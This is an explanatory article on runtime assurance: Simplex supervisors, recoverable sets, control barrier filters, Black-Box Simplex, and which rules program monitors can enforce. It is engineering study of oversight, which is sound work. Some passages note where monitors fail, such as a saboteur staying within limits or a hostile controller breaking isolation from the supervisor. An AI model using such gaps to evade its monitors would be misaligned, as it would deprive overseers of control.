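# What a Simple Verified Supervisor Can and Cannot Detect About a More Complex Controller

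## What are runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture?

Runtime assurance is a method of keeping a machine safe by checking it while it runs and intervening when it nears danger. Engineers use it when the program that normally controls the machine is too complicated to prove safe beforehand. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, pairs that program with a much simpler controller and a monitor that switches between the two. Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, and engineers have since applied the idea to aircraft, spacecraft, cars and robots.

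Runtime assurance is needed because dangerous machines must meet a standard of safety that testing alone can't establish. In commercial aviation, the benchmark for a failure rare enough to tolerate is about one in a billion flight hours, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022). A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can establish such a figure by flying the aircraft and counting failures. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, reaches the same conclusion for life-critical software in general. Classical statistical methods require impractical amounts of testing, and models that extrapolate from the bugs already found and fixed do not solve the problem.

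Verification means establishing that a system meets its stated requirements. Its strictest form, the alternative to testing, is a mathematical proof that covers every permitted input. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report on this year's round of an annual contest of proof tools, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. In a typical task, a tool receives an image classifier and one image, and must show within a time limit that no alteration below a certain size changes the classifier's answer. Such a proof does not show that a car will avoid hitting a pedestrian, which also depends on the road, the cameras and the brakes. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, arguing that a proven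 property of a model is useful in practice only once somebody has connected it to the requirements of the whole system. They regard complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts as out of reach for now.

Neural networks fail in well-known ways. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) lists errors on objects unlike anything in the training data, errors caused by small malicious changes to the input that a human would not notice, and unpredictable delays in producing an answer.

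The problem predates neural networks. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives two older examples. In one, an aircraft's guidance system was too complex to certify to the highest safety level, yet it issued commands to an autopilot that was certified to that level. In the other, a patient recovering from major surgery may have a button that releases morphine from a pump. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, but the hospital still needs the pump and patient together to be safe.

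### The parts and what they do

Suppose a neural network is driving a car with a wall somewhere ahead. The network is the *complex controller*, the capable, unverified component that normally decides what the car does. A *fallback controller* can only brake as hard as possible until the car stops. A *monitor* reads the car's speed, its distance from the wall and the network's proposed command. A *switch* connects either the network or the fallback controller to the brakes and motor.

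Most of the time the monitor finds nothing wrong and the network's commands pass through unchanged. If a proposed command would bring the car to a point where full braking could no longer stop it before the wall, the switch transfers control to the fallback controller. Some designs return control to the network as soon as the dangerous condition has passed, while others also require a separate release condition, such as a human operator's approval.

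The monitor, switch and fallback controller together make up the *supervisor*, which is the part that engineers verify in the classic design. They can verify it because it is small. It calculates with speeds and distances, and contains nothing about lanes, traffic lights or routes. The fallback controller would be poor at everyday driving, but it only has to keep the car from hitting the wall. Hobbs and colleagues stress that verifying the supervisor gets no harder as the complex controller grows, and that engineers need not repeat the work each time they change the complex controller. Zheng and colleagues describe the arrangement as separating capability from authority, since the network's control over the car is conditional however capable the network is.

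### Where Simplex came from

The original problem was outdated software in factories and defence systems, not artificial intelligence. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes operators who kept such software because they were afraid to replace it. In one anecdote, a research department had found a way to improve a plant's yield and quality with a minor software change. But the technician who wrote the control code had left the company, the last attempt to modify it had stopped production, and the line manager refused to let anyone try again.

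Engineers usually protected against computer failure by running identical copies of a program on several machines and taking a majority vote. The copies share any design errors, so voting does not protect against them. Voting also makes upgrades difficult. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old copies outvote the new ones and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

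Sha and colleagues proposed that the versions need not agree, so long as each satisfies the same basic requirements. Their example is an airliner's oxygen mask, which is a poor substitute for a pressurised cabin but meets the basic requirement of keeping passengers alive. New software could therefore run the plant straight away, while trusted software monitored the plant and took back control if the plant left its permitted limits. They demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum, a rod that a computer has to keep balanced on end. They invited audience members to rewrite the control program while it was running and to add any bugs they liked. Good changes improved the balancing, and bad ones did not make it worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the same scheme to a semiconductor manufacturing process. *Architecture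 Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a thesis that Sha supervised, lists other prototypes, including a diving controller for a model submarine and a controller for the F-16 fighter.

Sha turned the technique into a general principle in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". According to Foo's lecture slides on the paper, it starts from the observations that complexity breeds bugs, that the last few bugs cost far more to find than the first few, and that every budget is finite. A team that splits its money between several elaborate versions of a program may end up with a less reliable system than a team that builds one version well. It helps to have a simple, dependable core that handles the critical functions. In power steering, an example from the course slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, the powered system makes steering easy, and a mechanical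 backup keeps the car steerable when the power fails.

This design has several variants. Classic Simplex *switches* from one controller to the other. A *safety filter* instead adjusts the complex controller's command, typically by computing the permitted command closest to the one proposed, so it intervenes more gently than a sudden full brake would. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a third variant, in which the fallback controller is unverified. The monitor checks each backup plan as the fallback controller produces it and keeps the last plan that passed, so the check must be proven correct instead of the fallback controller.

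### Safe, recoverable and verified

Runtime assurance distinguishes two sets of states that are easy to confuse. The *safe set* contains every state in which the safety rule currently holds. The *recoverable set* contains the states from which the fallback controller can keep the machine inside the safe set from then on. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. If the safety rule is that the car has not hit the wall, the car is in the safe set, but it is not in the recoverable set because no brake can stop it in time.

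For a car heading straight at a wall the boundary is easy to write down. If *v* is the speed, *d* the distance to the wall and *a* the strongest deceleration the brakes can produce, the car can still stop when

*v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it at 8 metres per second squared, needs 25 metres to stop. It is recoverable if an obstacle is 26 metres ahead, but at 24 metres it can no longer stop in time, even though it stays in the safe set for another second or so. The supervisor therefore has to act at the edge of the recoverable set, because at the edge of the safe set it is too late. The recoverable set depends on the particular machine and its fallback controller. Worn brakes shrink it, and so does a fallback controller that brakes less hard than it could.

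The technical literature has other names for nearly everything described here. The most misleading is "safe set", which Hobbs and colleagues use for the smaller, recoverable set.

| Term used here | Sha's 2001 paper, after Foo | Hobbs and colleagues | Mehmood and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex controller | High-performance control subsystem | Primary controller | Advanced controller |
| Monitor and switch | Decision logic | Monitor and decision logic | Decision module |
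| Fallback controller | High-assurance control subsystem | Backup controller | Baseline controller |
| Safe set | Admissible states | Constraint set | Admissible states |
| Recoverable set | Recovery region | Safe set | States with a permanently safe command sequence |

A monitor can make two kinds of error: a *missed hazard*, when it fails to act in a dangerous situation, and a *false alarm*, when it intervenes unnecessarily. Hobbs and colleagues follow statistical convention in calling false alarms Type I errors and missed hazards Type II, but other writers reverse the numbers, so the names are clearer. With imperfect sensors, making the monitor act earlier usually reduces missed hazards but increases false alarms. How much of each to accept depends on the machine. A lift can accept more false alarms, because doors that reopen for no reason are a nuisance, while doors that close on somebody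 are dangerous. Fighter pilots are less tolerant of false alarms. One told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots turn off their collision-avoidance system and lose its protection.

Verification also guarantees less than the word suggests. It checks whether a system meets its requirements, and engineers use a separate process, called validation, to check whether those requirements are the right ones. A supervisor proven to keep the car from hitting walls may still let it drive off a cliff. The proof is also about a mathematical model of the car, so it no longer applies if the real car differs too much from the model. According to Crenshaw, Simplex protects only those safety properties that the system can observe, and only against faults that its developers anticipated. In her example, the early pendulum prototype could not have prevented a fall caused by a broken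 sensor.

### Danger, fault and motive

Someone who puts a supervisor over a complex controller may want it to warn that harm is near, to warn that the controller is not doing what its designers intended, or to explain why the controller acts as it does. The last is the most ambitious. If a car swerves towards a wall, the supervisor would have to identify whether the cause was a programming error, a misleading shadow on the road or, in a controller capable of having aims, an aim that nobody meant it to have. Simplex was designed to detect danger. It can do that very well while providing little information about faults and none about why the controller acts as it does.

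Sha explains the choice with a sorting program. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting routine that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The computer can run the fast one, check that its output is in order, and use the slow one if the check fails. A moving machine often has no such test, because nobody can say whether a particular steering command was correct. Sha's supervisor therefore checks whether the system will remain recoverable. It rejects a command that might make the system unstable, and allows a command, correct or not, if the simple controller could recover from the resulting state.

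A controller's faults don't always cause danger, and danger can have other causes. If a faulty network steers badly around an empty car park, the supervisor will never intervene. But it may have to intervene when another driver cuts in front of a network that is driving faultlessly. A log of interventions is therefore weak evidence about the controller. One would expect a year without a takeover from a sound controller, but also from a defective one that has driven only on easy roads.

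Sha and colleagues deliberately left the controllers' internal states out of their checks so that programs with different internals could replace each other. They also offered an optional test for faults, which compares the new controller's output with that of a trusted one. They reasoned that any reasonable controller will push hard in the same direction when the plant is far from where it should be. More recently, Nesti and colleagues noted that a monitor could read a network's internal activations or look for inputs unlike its training data, though they left such methods to future work. Zheng and colleagues want the monitor to check whether the assumptions behind the learned components still hold. These additions may be worth having, but they tend to complicate the supervisor, which was trusted because it was simple.

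The clearest example of a supervisor that works without identifying motive is a second prototype from 1995, in which three computers shared control of a plant. One ran the plant while the others monitored the results, and if a majority detected that it had broken the limits, another computer took over. According to Sha and colleagues, the system withstood even deliberate sabotage by someone with full administrative control of one machine. It could not recognise sabotage, because the monitoring computers only compared the plant with its limits, and it responded to a saboteur in the same way as to a typing error. The morphine pump must likewise be safe whether a patient presses the button out of pain, out of confusion or by accident, without anyone finding out which it was. However, the prototype would not have stopped a saboteur who did damage while staying within the limits.

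## How can a simple monitor keep a system safe without understanding its controller?

A monitor does not need to know what its controller will do next, because physics limits how much the controller can do before the next check. A car's engine, for example, can add only so much speed in a tenth of a second, no matter who is driving. The monitor calculates where the machine would be after the most dangerous command possible in the next control period. It leaves the complex controller in charge only if the fallback controller could still keep the machine safe from there.

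### The proof

Let *R* be the recoverable set, and suppose the machine is in *R* at the start of a control period. There are two cases.

- The monitor leaves the complex controller in charge. It does this only after checking that every possible command leads to a state in *R*, so the machine ends the period in *R*.
- The fallback controller takes over. From a recoverable state it can keep the machine safe indefinitely, so after one period of its control the machine is still in a recoverable state.

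Either way, the machine is in *R* when the next period begins, and the same reasoning applies to that period and every later one. This is a proof by induction, and its only starting condition is that the machine is in *R* when it is switched on. Since *R* lies inside the safe set, the machine never breaks the safety rule. The check has to cover the whole period, not just its end. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a simulation that tests only sampled moments could miss a violation between them, so engineers sample more finely or add a margin.

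The same proof works for a monitor that reads the controller's proposed command and checks only where that command leads. This monitor intervenes less often because it does not have to allow for other commands the controller might have issued. But it must sit between the controller and the motor, and the command it approves must stay in force until the next check.

The proof does not refer to the controller's code, training or purpose. The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that Hobbs and colleagues describe, depends on this. Outsiders upload their own programs over the internet to drive a swarm of small robots around a 12-by-14-foot arena. Verifying each program beforehand would take the staff far too long, so a safety filter treats every program as a black box and changes only the commands that would make robots collide. The supervisor does need a good model of the robots.

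### A car and a stationary obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The monitor checks the car every 0.1 seconds. The engine can accelerate the car at no more than 3 metres per second squared, and the fallback controller brakes at 6.

The worst command is full throttle. In 0.1 seconds it would carry the car 2.0 metres and bring it to 20.3 metres per second. Braking from that speed takes 20.3² / (2 × 6), or 34.3 metres. The monitor must therefore intervene at any gap under about 36.4 metres. In general, for speed *v*, control period *τ*, greatest acceleration *A* and fallback braking *b*, the smallest acceptable gap is

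*d* = *vτ* + ½*Aτ*² + (*v* + *Aτ*)² / (2*b*).

Suppose the gap is 38 metres and the network, for whatever reason, commands full throttle. The monitor allows it because the gap exceeds the required 36.4 metres. One period later, the gap is 36.0 metres, the speed is 20.3 metres per second, and the formula requires 37.4 metres. The fallback controller brakes, and if it keeps control, the car stops about 1.6 metres short of the obstacle. If the supervisor instead returns control as soon as the formula permits, the network regains control at 10.7 metres per second. Another tenth of a second of full throttle uses up nearly all the spare distance, and the car stops less than 2 centimetres from the obstacle. The guarantee holds, but the margin is uncomfortably small, so real designs add a buffer.

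If rain reduces the available braking to 4 metres per second squared, the formula requires a gap of 53.5 metres. A monitor still using 6 would not intervene until the gap was 36.4 metres, and in the worst case the car would hit the obstacle at about 11.7 metres per second, or 42 km/h. The induction is still valid, but it does not cover this case because it assumes the braking available on a dry road.

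Some designers of self-driving cars use the same reasoning. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, developed at Mobileye. The rules allow a following car some response time before it starts to brake. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, treats the car's behaviour during that time as arbitrary, so the gap must be large enough even if the car accelerates fully. If the obstacle is a moving car, the formula subtracts the distance in which that car could stop at its hardest braking (*Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification*, 2022, gives the full formula). With both cars at 20 metres per second and a front car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the required gap falls from 36.4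 metres for a stationary obstacle to 11.4 metres. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rule for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars meeting head-on.

### Finding the recoverable set

For a car on a straight road, basic algebra gives the recoverable set. Most machines have more variables, which interact and follow nonlinear laws, so engineers have to estimate the set. If the estimate leaves out some recoverable states, the machine is still safe, but the fallback controller takes over earlier than necessary. The estimate must not include any unrecoverable states, because even one invalidates the safety proof.

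The oldest method uses a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns each state a number that falls whenever the fallback controller is in charge. The number is like the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl. The marble keeps losing energy to friction, so it can never climb above its starting height. Similarly, under fallback control, the machine can't leave the region of states whose numbers are below a given level. If that whole region lies inside the safe set, every state in it is recoverable.

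Hobbs and colleagues work through a weight on a damped spring, whose position *x* and velocity *y* must both stay between −1 and 1. Their function is

*V* = 1.2*x*² + 0.2*xy* + 1.1*y*².

Under the fallback controller, *V* falls at the rate 0.2*x*² + 2*y*², so it never rises. The states with *V* ≤ 1 form an ellipse that fits inside the permitted square, and the monitor only has to compute *V* from two measurements. However, the ellipse fills only about 69% of the square. Some states outside it are also recoverable, and the supervisor will intervene in those unnecessarily.

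When the equations of motion are linear, a computer can find such an ellipse by solving a system of matrix inequalities. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), engineers have designed Simplex systems this way for tasks as complicated as automated F-16 landing manoeuvres. No comparable method exists for nonlinear machines, and Mehmood and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to wider use of the classic design.

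*Reachability analysis* follows a whole set of possible states instead of a single path. It can allow for a gust of wind or an inexact measurement, as long as each has a known bound. Representing the sets is difficult. A program might enclose a curved set in a box that also contains states the machine could never reach. Each step of the calculation starts from the previous step's box, so the excess accumulates. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describe how this "wrapping effect" leads to premature takeovers.

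Engineers can also calculate the exact boundary by working backwards from the forbidden states, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with 100 points along each axis has 10,000 points for the car's two variables, speed and distance, and 10,000 trillion for a simplified model of a fighter jet with eight variables.

A cheaper approach is to *simulate the fallback controller* from wherever the machine happens to be. The supervisor then needs no map of the recoverable set, since it only has to find out whether one particular state belongs to it. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used this method on an F-16. Write φ(*t*, *x*) for the state that the machine reaches if it starts in state *x* and the fallback controller flies it for *t* seconds. Let *h* be the margin by which a state satisfies the safety rule,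 such as the height above a minimum altitude. Let *g* be the margin by which a state lies inside a small *backup set*, where the fallback controller is already known to keep the machine safe for ever. The supervisor simulates *T* seconds ahead and calculates

*H*(*x*) = the smaller of *g*(φ(*T*, *x*)) and the least value of *h*(φ(*t*, *x*)) for *t* between 0 and *T*.

If *H*(*x*) is zero or more, the fallback controller can reach the backup set in time without breaking the rule on the way, so *x* is recoverable. Singletary and colleagues call the states that pass this test the implicit safe set. For the car, the backup set is the states in which it is stationary, and the simulation is of a full stop. From 20 metres per second and a gap of 40 metres, the car stops with 6.7 metres to spare.

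An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so Singletary and colleagues chose a 180-degree turn at constant altitude as the fallback manoeuvre. The turn leads away from forbidden airspace and respects a minimum and maximum height, so one manoeuvre serves several rules, and *h* is the smallest of their margins. Separate supervisors for separate rules can interfere with each other. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that handles the most critical danger first, so it might avoid the ground by flying into a prohibited zone.

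Simulation replaces some of the analysis done during design with computation on the machine itself. A larger backup set takes more analysis beforehand but allows a shorter simulation, which is less sensitive to noise and to errors in the model.

### Correcting a command gradually

A safety filter needs a way to restrict the controller more as the system nears the edge of the recoverable set. The usual tool is a *control barrier function*, which is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. In the simplest version, the filter prevents the function from decreasing faster than a constant *α* times its current value. This hardly restricts the controller far from the edge, but at the edge, where the value is zero, the function cannot decrease at all.

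For the car on a dry road, a suitable function is *h* = 12*d* − *v*², where *d* is the gap. If *u* is the acceleration, the rule works out as

*u* ≤ *αh* / (2*v*) − 6.

With *α* set to 1 per second, a filter on a car travelling at 20 metres per second begins to limit the throttle at a gap of about 63 metres. At 50 metres it requires gentle braking of 1 metre per second squared, and at 33.3 metres it requires the maximum of 6. With *α* set to 5, the filter allows full throttle until the gap is about 39 metres, and then the braking is much more abrupt. These figures ignore the delay between checks. Hobbs and colleagues describe the choice of *α* as a trade-off between an early, gentle intervention and a late, sharp one.

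Accounts differ on how smoothly barrier filters work in practice. Hobbs and colleagues count smoothness as an advantage over Simplex, whose switch can flip rapidly back and forth and wear out the machinery. Jäger and colleagues say barrier filters can also switch rapidly, because small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off. The two accounts are probably compatible, since the first describes an ideal filter and the second a real one with noisy measurements. Jäger and colleagues also say that how to construct a valid barrier function for a nonlinear machine with limited actuators is an open problem, and warn that the search for the closest permitted command may not produce an answer in time.

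Singletary and colleagues avoid this search altogether by *blending* the two controllers' commands. If *u*₁ is the complex controller's command and *u*₂ the fallback controller's, the machine receives

*u* = (1 − *λ*)*u*₁ + *λu*₂, where *λ* = *e*^(−*β* max{0, *H*(*x*)}).

The constant *β* sets how late the blending begins. If *H* is in metres and *β* is 0.1, the fallback controller's share is under 1% at a margin of 50 metres, 37% at 10 metres and 100% at zero. In 2024 flight tests, this filter kept the jet within its altitude and airspace limits while the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

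Averaging two sensible commands can produce a bad one. If the complex controller steers left around a tree and the fallback controller steers right, an equal blend sends the car straight at the tree. Jäger and colleagues mention such cancellation as a reason blended designs are hard to certify. The theorem that Singletary and colleagues rely on still holds, because at the edge of the recoverable set *λ* equals 1 and the fallback controller has sole command. So in the ideal model the car still misses the tree, though the ride may be uncomfortable.

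### Guarantees with an unverified fallback

All of these methods assume a fallback controller that somebody has analysed. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) relaxes this requirement slightly by letting the complex controller leave the region where the fallback controller is known to work, but only if it first supplies a sequence of commands that leads back. The supervisor simulates the sequence and stores it. If the complex controller later fails to supply a valid way back, the supervisor runs the stored sequence and then hands control permanently to the fallback controller.

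Black-Box Simplex goes further and trusts neither controller. In each control period:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller proposes a plan that begins with this command and ends in a condition that is safe indefinitely. For the car, the plan might be one period of acceleration followed by braking to a halt.
3. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the monitor carries out its first command and stores the rest.
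4. If the plan is unsafe, or arrives too late, the monitor carries out the next command of the plan it already has.

Here the induction is on the stored plan. The machine starts with a safe plan, and the monitor only replaces it with another safe one, so the machine always has a safe plan to follow, however often the fallback controller is wrong.

Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor could ensure safety just by rejecting every new plan. They therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency: the supervisor never intervenes if the complex controller issues only recoverable commands, the fallback controller always finds a safe plan where one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Real components will fall short of these conditions, and each shortfall will cause some needless interventions.

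Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in two simulations. In one, robots started on a circle with a radius of 10 units, and each had to cross to the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units from the others. Both controllers planned by numerical optimisation, which the researchers cut short to make the controllers unreliable. In a run with seven robots, the fallback controller produced a plan in which two robots' paths crossed. The monitor rejected it and used the previous plan, and the two robots avoided a collision. In a run with twelve robots, the monitor rejected ten plans. All twelve robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

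The other simulation sent F-16s towards the centre of a circle from evenly spaced points on its edge. The fallback controller was a set of neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance table of hundreds of gigabytes. The original system was designed mainly for two aircraft. With three aircraft and only the networks in control, two aircraft passed within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Under Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft it was 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft circled the centre as if at a roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

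These results are impressive for controllers that fail so readily, but the monitor's task was easier because it used the simulation's own flight model to predict the aircraft's movements, so its predictions could hardly be wrong. The monitor's speed is also a concern. On a laptop, the flight model ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the controllers made a new decision every two seconds. In two seconds the laptop could look about 110 seconds ahead for one aircraft but only about 7 seconds ahead for fifteen, and crossing the circle took nearly two minutes. A fleet would need a processor for each aircraft or much faster code. In *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, a two-page summary of the work, Mehmood, Bak and colleagues accept that the monitor has become more complicated, but argue that making a check run faster is easier than proving a controller safe.

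### What the guarantee assumes

Whichever method engineers choose, the proof depends on several conditions that the supervisor cannot establish by itself.

- *The model of the machine is correct, or wrong only within a known bound.* The wet road broke this condition. Singletary and colleagues modelled their jet as a point mass with simplified actuators, and in flight the force on the pilot exceeded its limit by fractions of a *g* because the real actuators behaved less simply. Engineers can add a bounded disturbance to the model, but then somebody has to choose the bound.
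- *The monitor knows the true state.* If a sensor reports a gap of 40 metres and the real gap is 30, the monitor will approve a command that it should have blocked.
- *The supervisor responds in time.* If the car's monitor took half a second instead of a tenth, the required gap would grow from 36.4 metres to 48.9. The slowest response is the one that counts. The monitor that Jäger and colleagues built for a wheeled robot took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 in the worst case, nearly 150 times longer, though still less than a tenth of the control period.
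- *The fallback controller works when called upon.* A proof about braking does not help if the brakes have failed. Black-Box Simplex dispenses with a correct fallback program, but it still needs brakes that carry out the stored plan.
- *The complex controller cannot interfere with the supervisor.* If the two share a computer, a faulty controller might crash it, use up its processing time or overwrite the monitor's memory. The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller itself, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes, so a failure of the shared operating system is outside the guarantee. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the untrusted controllers on separate hardware and setting a time limit, in case one of them enters an endless loop and never issues a command.

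Isolation is the only one of these conditions that a hostile controller could attack directly. The proof doesn't depend on the controller's intentions as long as isolation holds, but if it fails, the monitor no longer controls which commands reach the brakes.

### The cost in needless interventions

Engineers can make most of these assumptions safer by making them more pessimistic, but this causes false alarms. A monitor that always assumes a wet road will keep the car from hitting the obstacle in any weather the assumption covers. On a dry road, it will take over at 53.5 metres when 36.4 would have been enough, which at 20 metres per second is almost a second too early.

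The effect is more annoying at low speed. Suppose the network brakes steadily at 3 metres per second squared to stop just short of a wall, as a careful driver might when parking. The dry-road monitor, which guards against a sudden burst of throttle, would interrupt about 60 centimetres from the wall, and the wet-road monitor at about 3 metres. A monitor that checked the proposed command would not interrupt at all, because steady braking keeps the car recoverable throughout. The interruptions in this case happen largely because the monitor does not use the controller's next command, and checking that one command is enough to prevent them.

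Looking further ahead can also help avoid unnecessary interventions. In a simulation with four F-16s, the collision-avoidance networks acting alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. Under Black-Box Simplex, the aircraft came as close as 1,600 feet, just above the required 1,500, and flew much straighter courses. Both versions were safe, but the networks alone diverted aircraft unnecessarily. Minimum separation measures unnecessary diversion only indirectly. Hobbs and colleagues suggest also recording how long the fallback controller is in control and how much the supervisor changes each command.

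Jäger and colleagues try to recover some of the lost freedom by preparing several recoverable sets in advance, each for a narrower range of conditions, and letting the supervisor combine the relevant ones while the machine runs. The supervisor can also choose among several fallback controllers. In the car example, it would use the 36.4-metre limit on dry roads and the 53.5-metre limit on wet ones. It would intervene less, but it would have to detect whether the road was wet, and mistaking a wet road for a dry one could cause the 42 km/h crash that the cautious limit prevents.

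## Which kinds of misbehaviour can a runtime monitor recognise in principle?

"Do not hit the obstacle" is an easy rule to monitor, because a collision happens at a definite moment and cannot be undone. People also want machines to finish their work, answer promptly and keep secrets, but a monitor cannot check some of these requirements, even with perfect sensors. Computer security researchers have worked out which rules a monitor can enforce. They usually study programs, and they describe a program's behaviour as a *trace*, the sequence of observations and actions it produces as it runs. Their results assume that the monitor sees every relevant event correctly.

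### Safety and liveness

A rule is a *safety property* if any trace that breaks it does so after finitely many steps, and no continuation can undo the violation. For example, "never send a message after reading a file" is a safety property, because once a program has read a file and then sent a message, it has broken the rule whatever it does next.

A *liveness property* requires something to happen eventually, and every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it. One example is the rule "the shop eventually serves every customer who pays." Even if a customer has waited ten years, the shop might still serve them tomorrow, so nobody can identify a moment when the shop broke the rule.

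"Safety" and "liveness" are technical terms here, and which one applies to a rule does not depend on how much harm breaking it would cause. For example, "never print the letter q" is a safety property, and "the ambulance eventually arrives" is a liveness property. Many rules combine the two kinds. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) gives the example of a program that must eventually finish and must never open private files.

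### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

The simplest monitor checks each step a program is about to take and stops the program if that step would break a rule. Firewalls and the access checks in operating systems work this way. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

1. The monitor sees only one run of the program, so the rule must be one that a single trace can obey or break by itself.
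2. The monitor cannot see the future. If the trace so far breaks the rule, the program might halt at that point, so the monitor cannot let the breach stand in the hope that later steps will repair it. It can therefore enforce the rule only if a breach is permanent.
3. The monitor has to reject a bad trace after a finite number of steps, so every violation must show at some definite point.

A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property.

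The monitor needs only one bit of memory to enforce the rule about files and messages. The bit records whether the program has read a file. After that, the monitor stops the program the first time it tries to send anything, however complicated the program is. Defining "send" is the hard part, because a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and Schneider points out that the rule has to cover them all.

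In another of his examples, a monitor stops a seller's program if, after taking a payment, it tries to do anything except provide the service. The program can still take the money and halt, because a monitor that can only stop a program cannot make it provide the service. Similarly, a supervisor that only keeps a car from hitting walls cannot make it arrive anywhere, because a car that stays parked also obeys the rule.

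Stopping a program early never breaks a safety property, so several monitors that work by stopping the same program can together enforce all their rules. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-flight, so its supervisor has to do something else, and that manoeuvre may break another rule, as when the supervisor avoids the ground by flying into prohibited airspace. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) makes the general point that no monitor can enforce a rule that forbids all of its own interventions. For example, a monitor that can only terminate programs cannot enforce a rule that programs must never terminate.

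### Deadlines and events that nobody can block

A deadline turns a liveness property into a rule that a monitor can check. A monitor can never recognise a violation of "the shop eventually serves every customer who pays", because the shop could still serve a waiting customer later. If the rule is "the shop serves every customer within ten minutes of payment", a monitor with a clock can recognise a violation as soon as the ten minutes are up.

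Whether the new rule is purely a safety property depends on how we judge a program that stops early. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) classes a rule that a program must release a resource within ten steps of acquiring it as a mixture of safety and liveness. It treats a program that still holds the resource after eight steps as violating the rule, even though the program could still comply by releasing the resource on the ninth. Schneider counts only an overrun as a violation, which makes a deadline a pure safety property.

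Recognising a missed deadline is easier than preventing one. A monitor can enforce a limit on program steps by stopping the program before it reaches the limit, but stopping the program does not keep a deadline in seconds from passing. Schneider therefore concluded that his kind of monitor cannot enforce some safety properties.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), made this precise by separating the events that a monitor can block from those that it can only observe. They compare two rules:

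- *After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.* The monitor cannot prevent the failure or the ticking of the clock, but it can block logins until enough time has passed. The rule is enforceable.
- *The system must deliver within three time units of a request.* The event that breaks this rule is a tick of the clock, which the monitor cannot block. It could refuse every request, but it would then also refuse those that the system would have met on time. The rule is a safety property but is not enforceable.

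Roughly, their condition is that every violation must come from an event that the monitor can block.

A monitor cannot stop a collision once the car's momentum makes it unavoidable, just as it cannot stop the clock. Simplex instead blocks an earlier event, the command that would take the car out of the recoverable set. A supervisor can prevent the late delivery in a similar way if a fallback program can make the delivery itself. If that takes one time unit, the supervisor must take over when two have passed, which will cause some false alarms.

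### Holding back and inserting actions

In their 2005 paper, Ligatti and colleagues studied monitors that can do more than stop a program. An *edit automaton* can suppress the program's actions and insert others. Its main technique is to withhold actions while simulating their effects for the program, then release them once the whole sequence is acceptable. Databases handle transactions similarly, keeping a group of changes invisible until the group is complete.

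An edit automaton, a monitor that can hold back a program's actions and release them later, can enforce some liveness properties. For example, a rule might require that a program which does anything at all must eventually run an audit. If a monitor that can only stop the program lets the first action through, the audit may never run, but if it stops the program, it may interrupt one that was about to run the audit. An edit automaton doesn't need to predict what the program will do, because it holds back every action until the program runs the audit. If the audit never runs, none of the actions takes effect, so the program has not broken the rule.

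The technique works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*. These are rules under which an endless trace is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are acceptable, so a program that obeys the rule keeps returning to points where its trace so far is acceptable. Every safety property is a renewal property, but the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens is not. A program might always open the next file before closing the previous one. It would eventually close every file, but at least one would always be open, so the edit automaton would never reach a point where it could release the actions.

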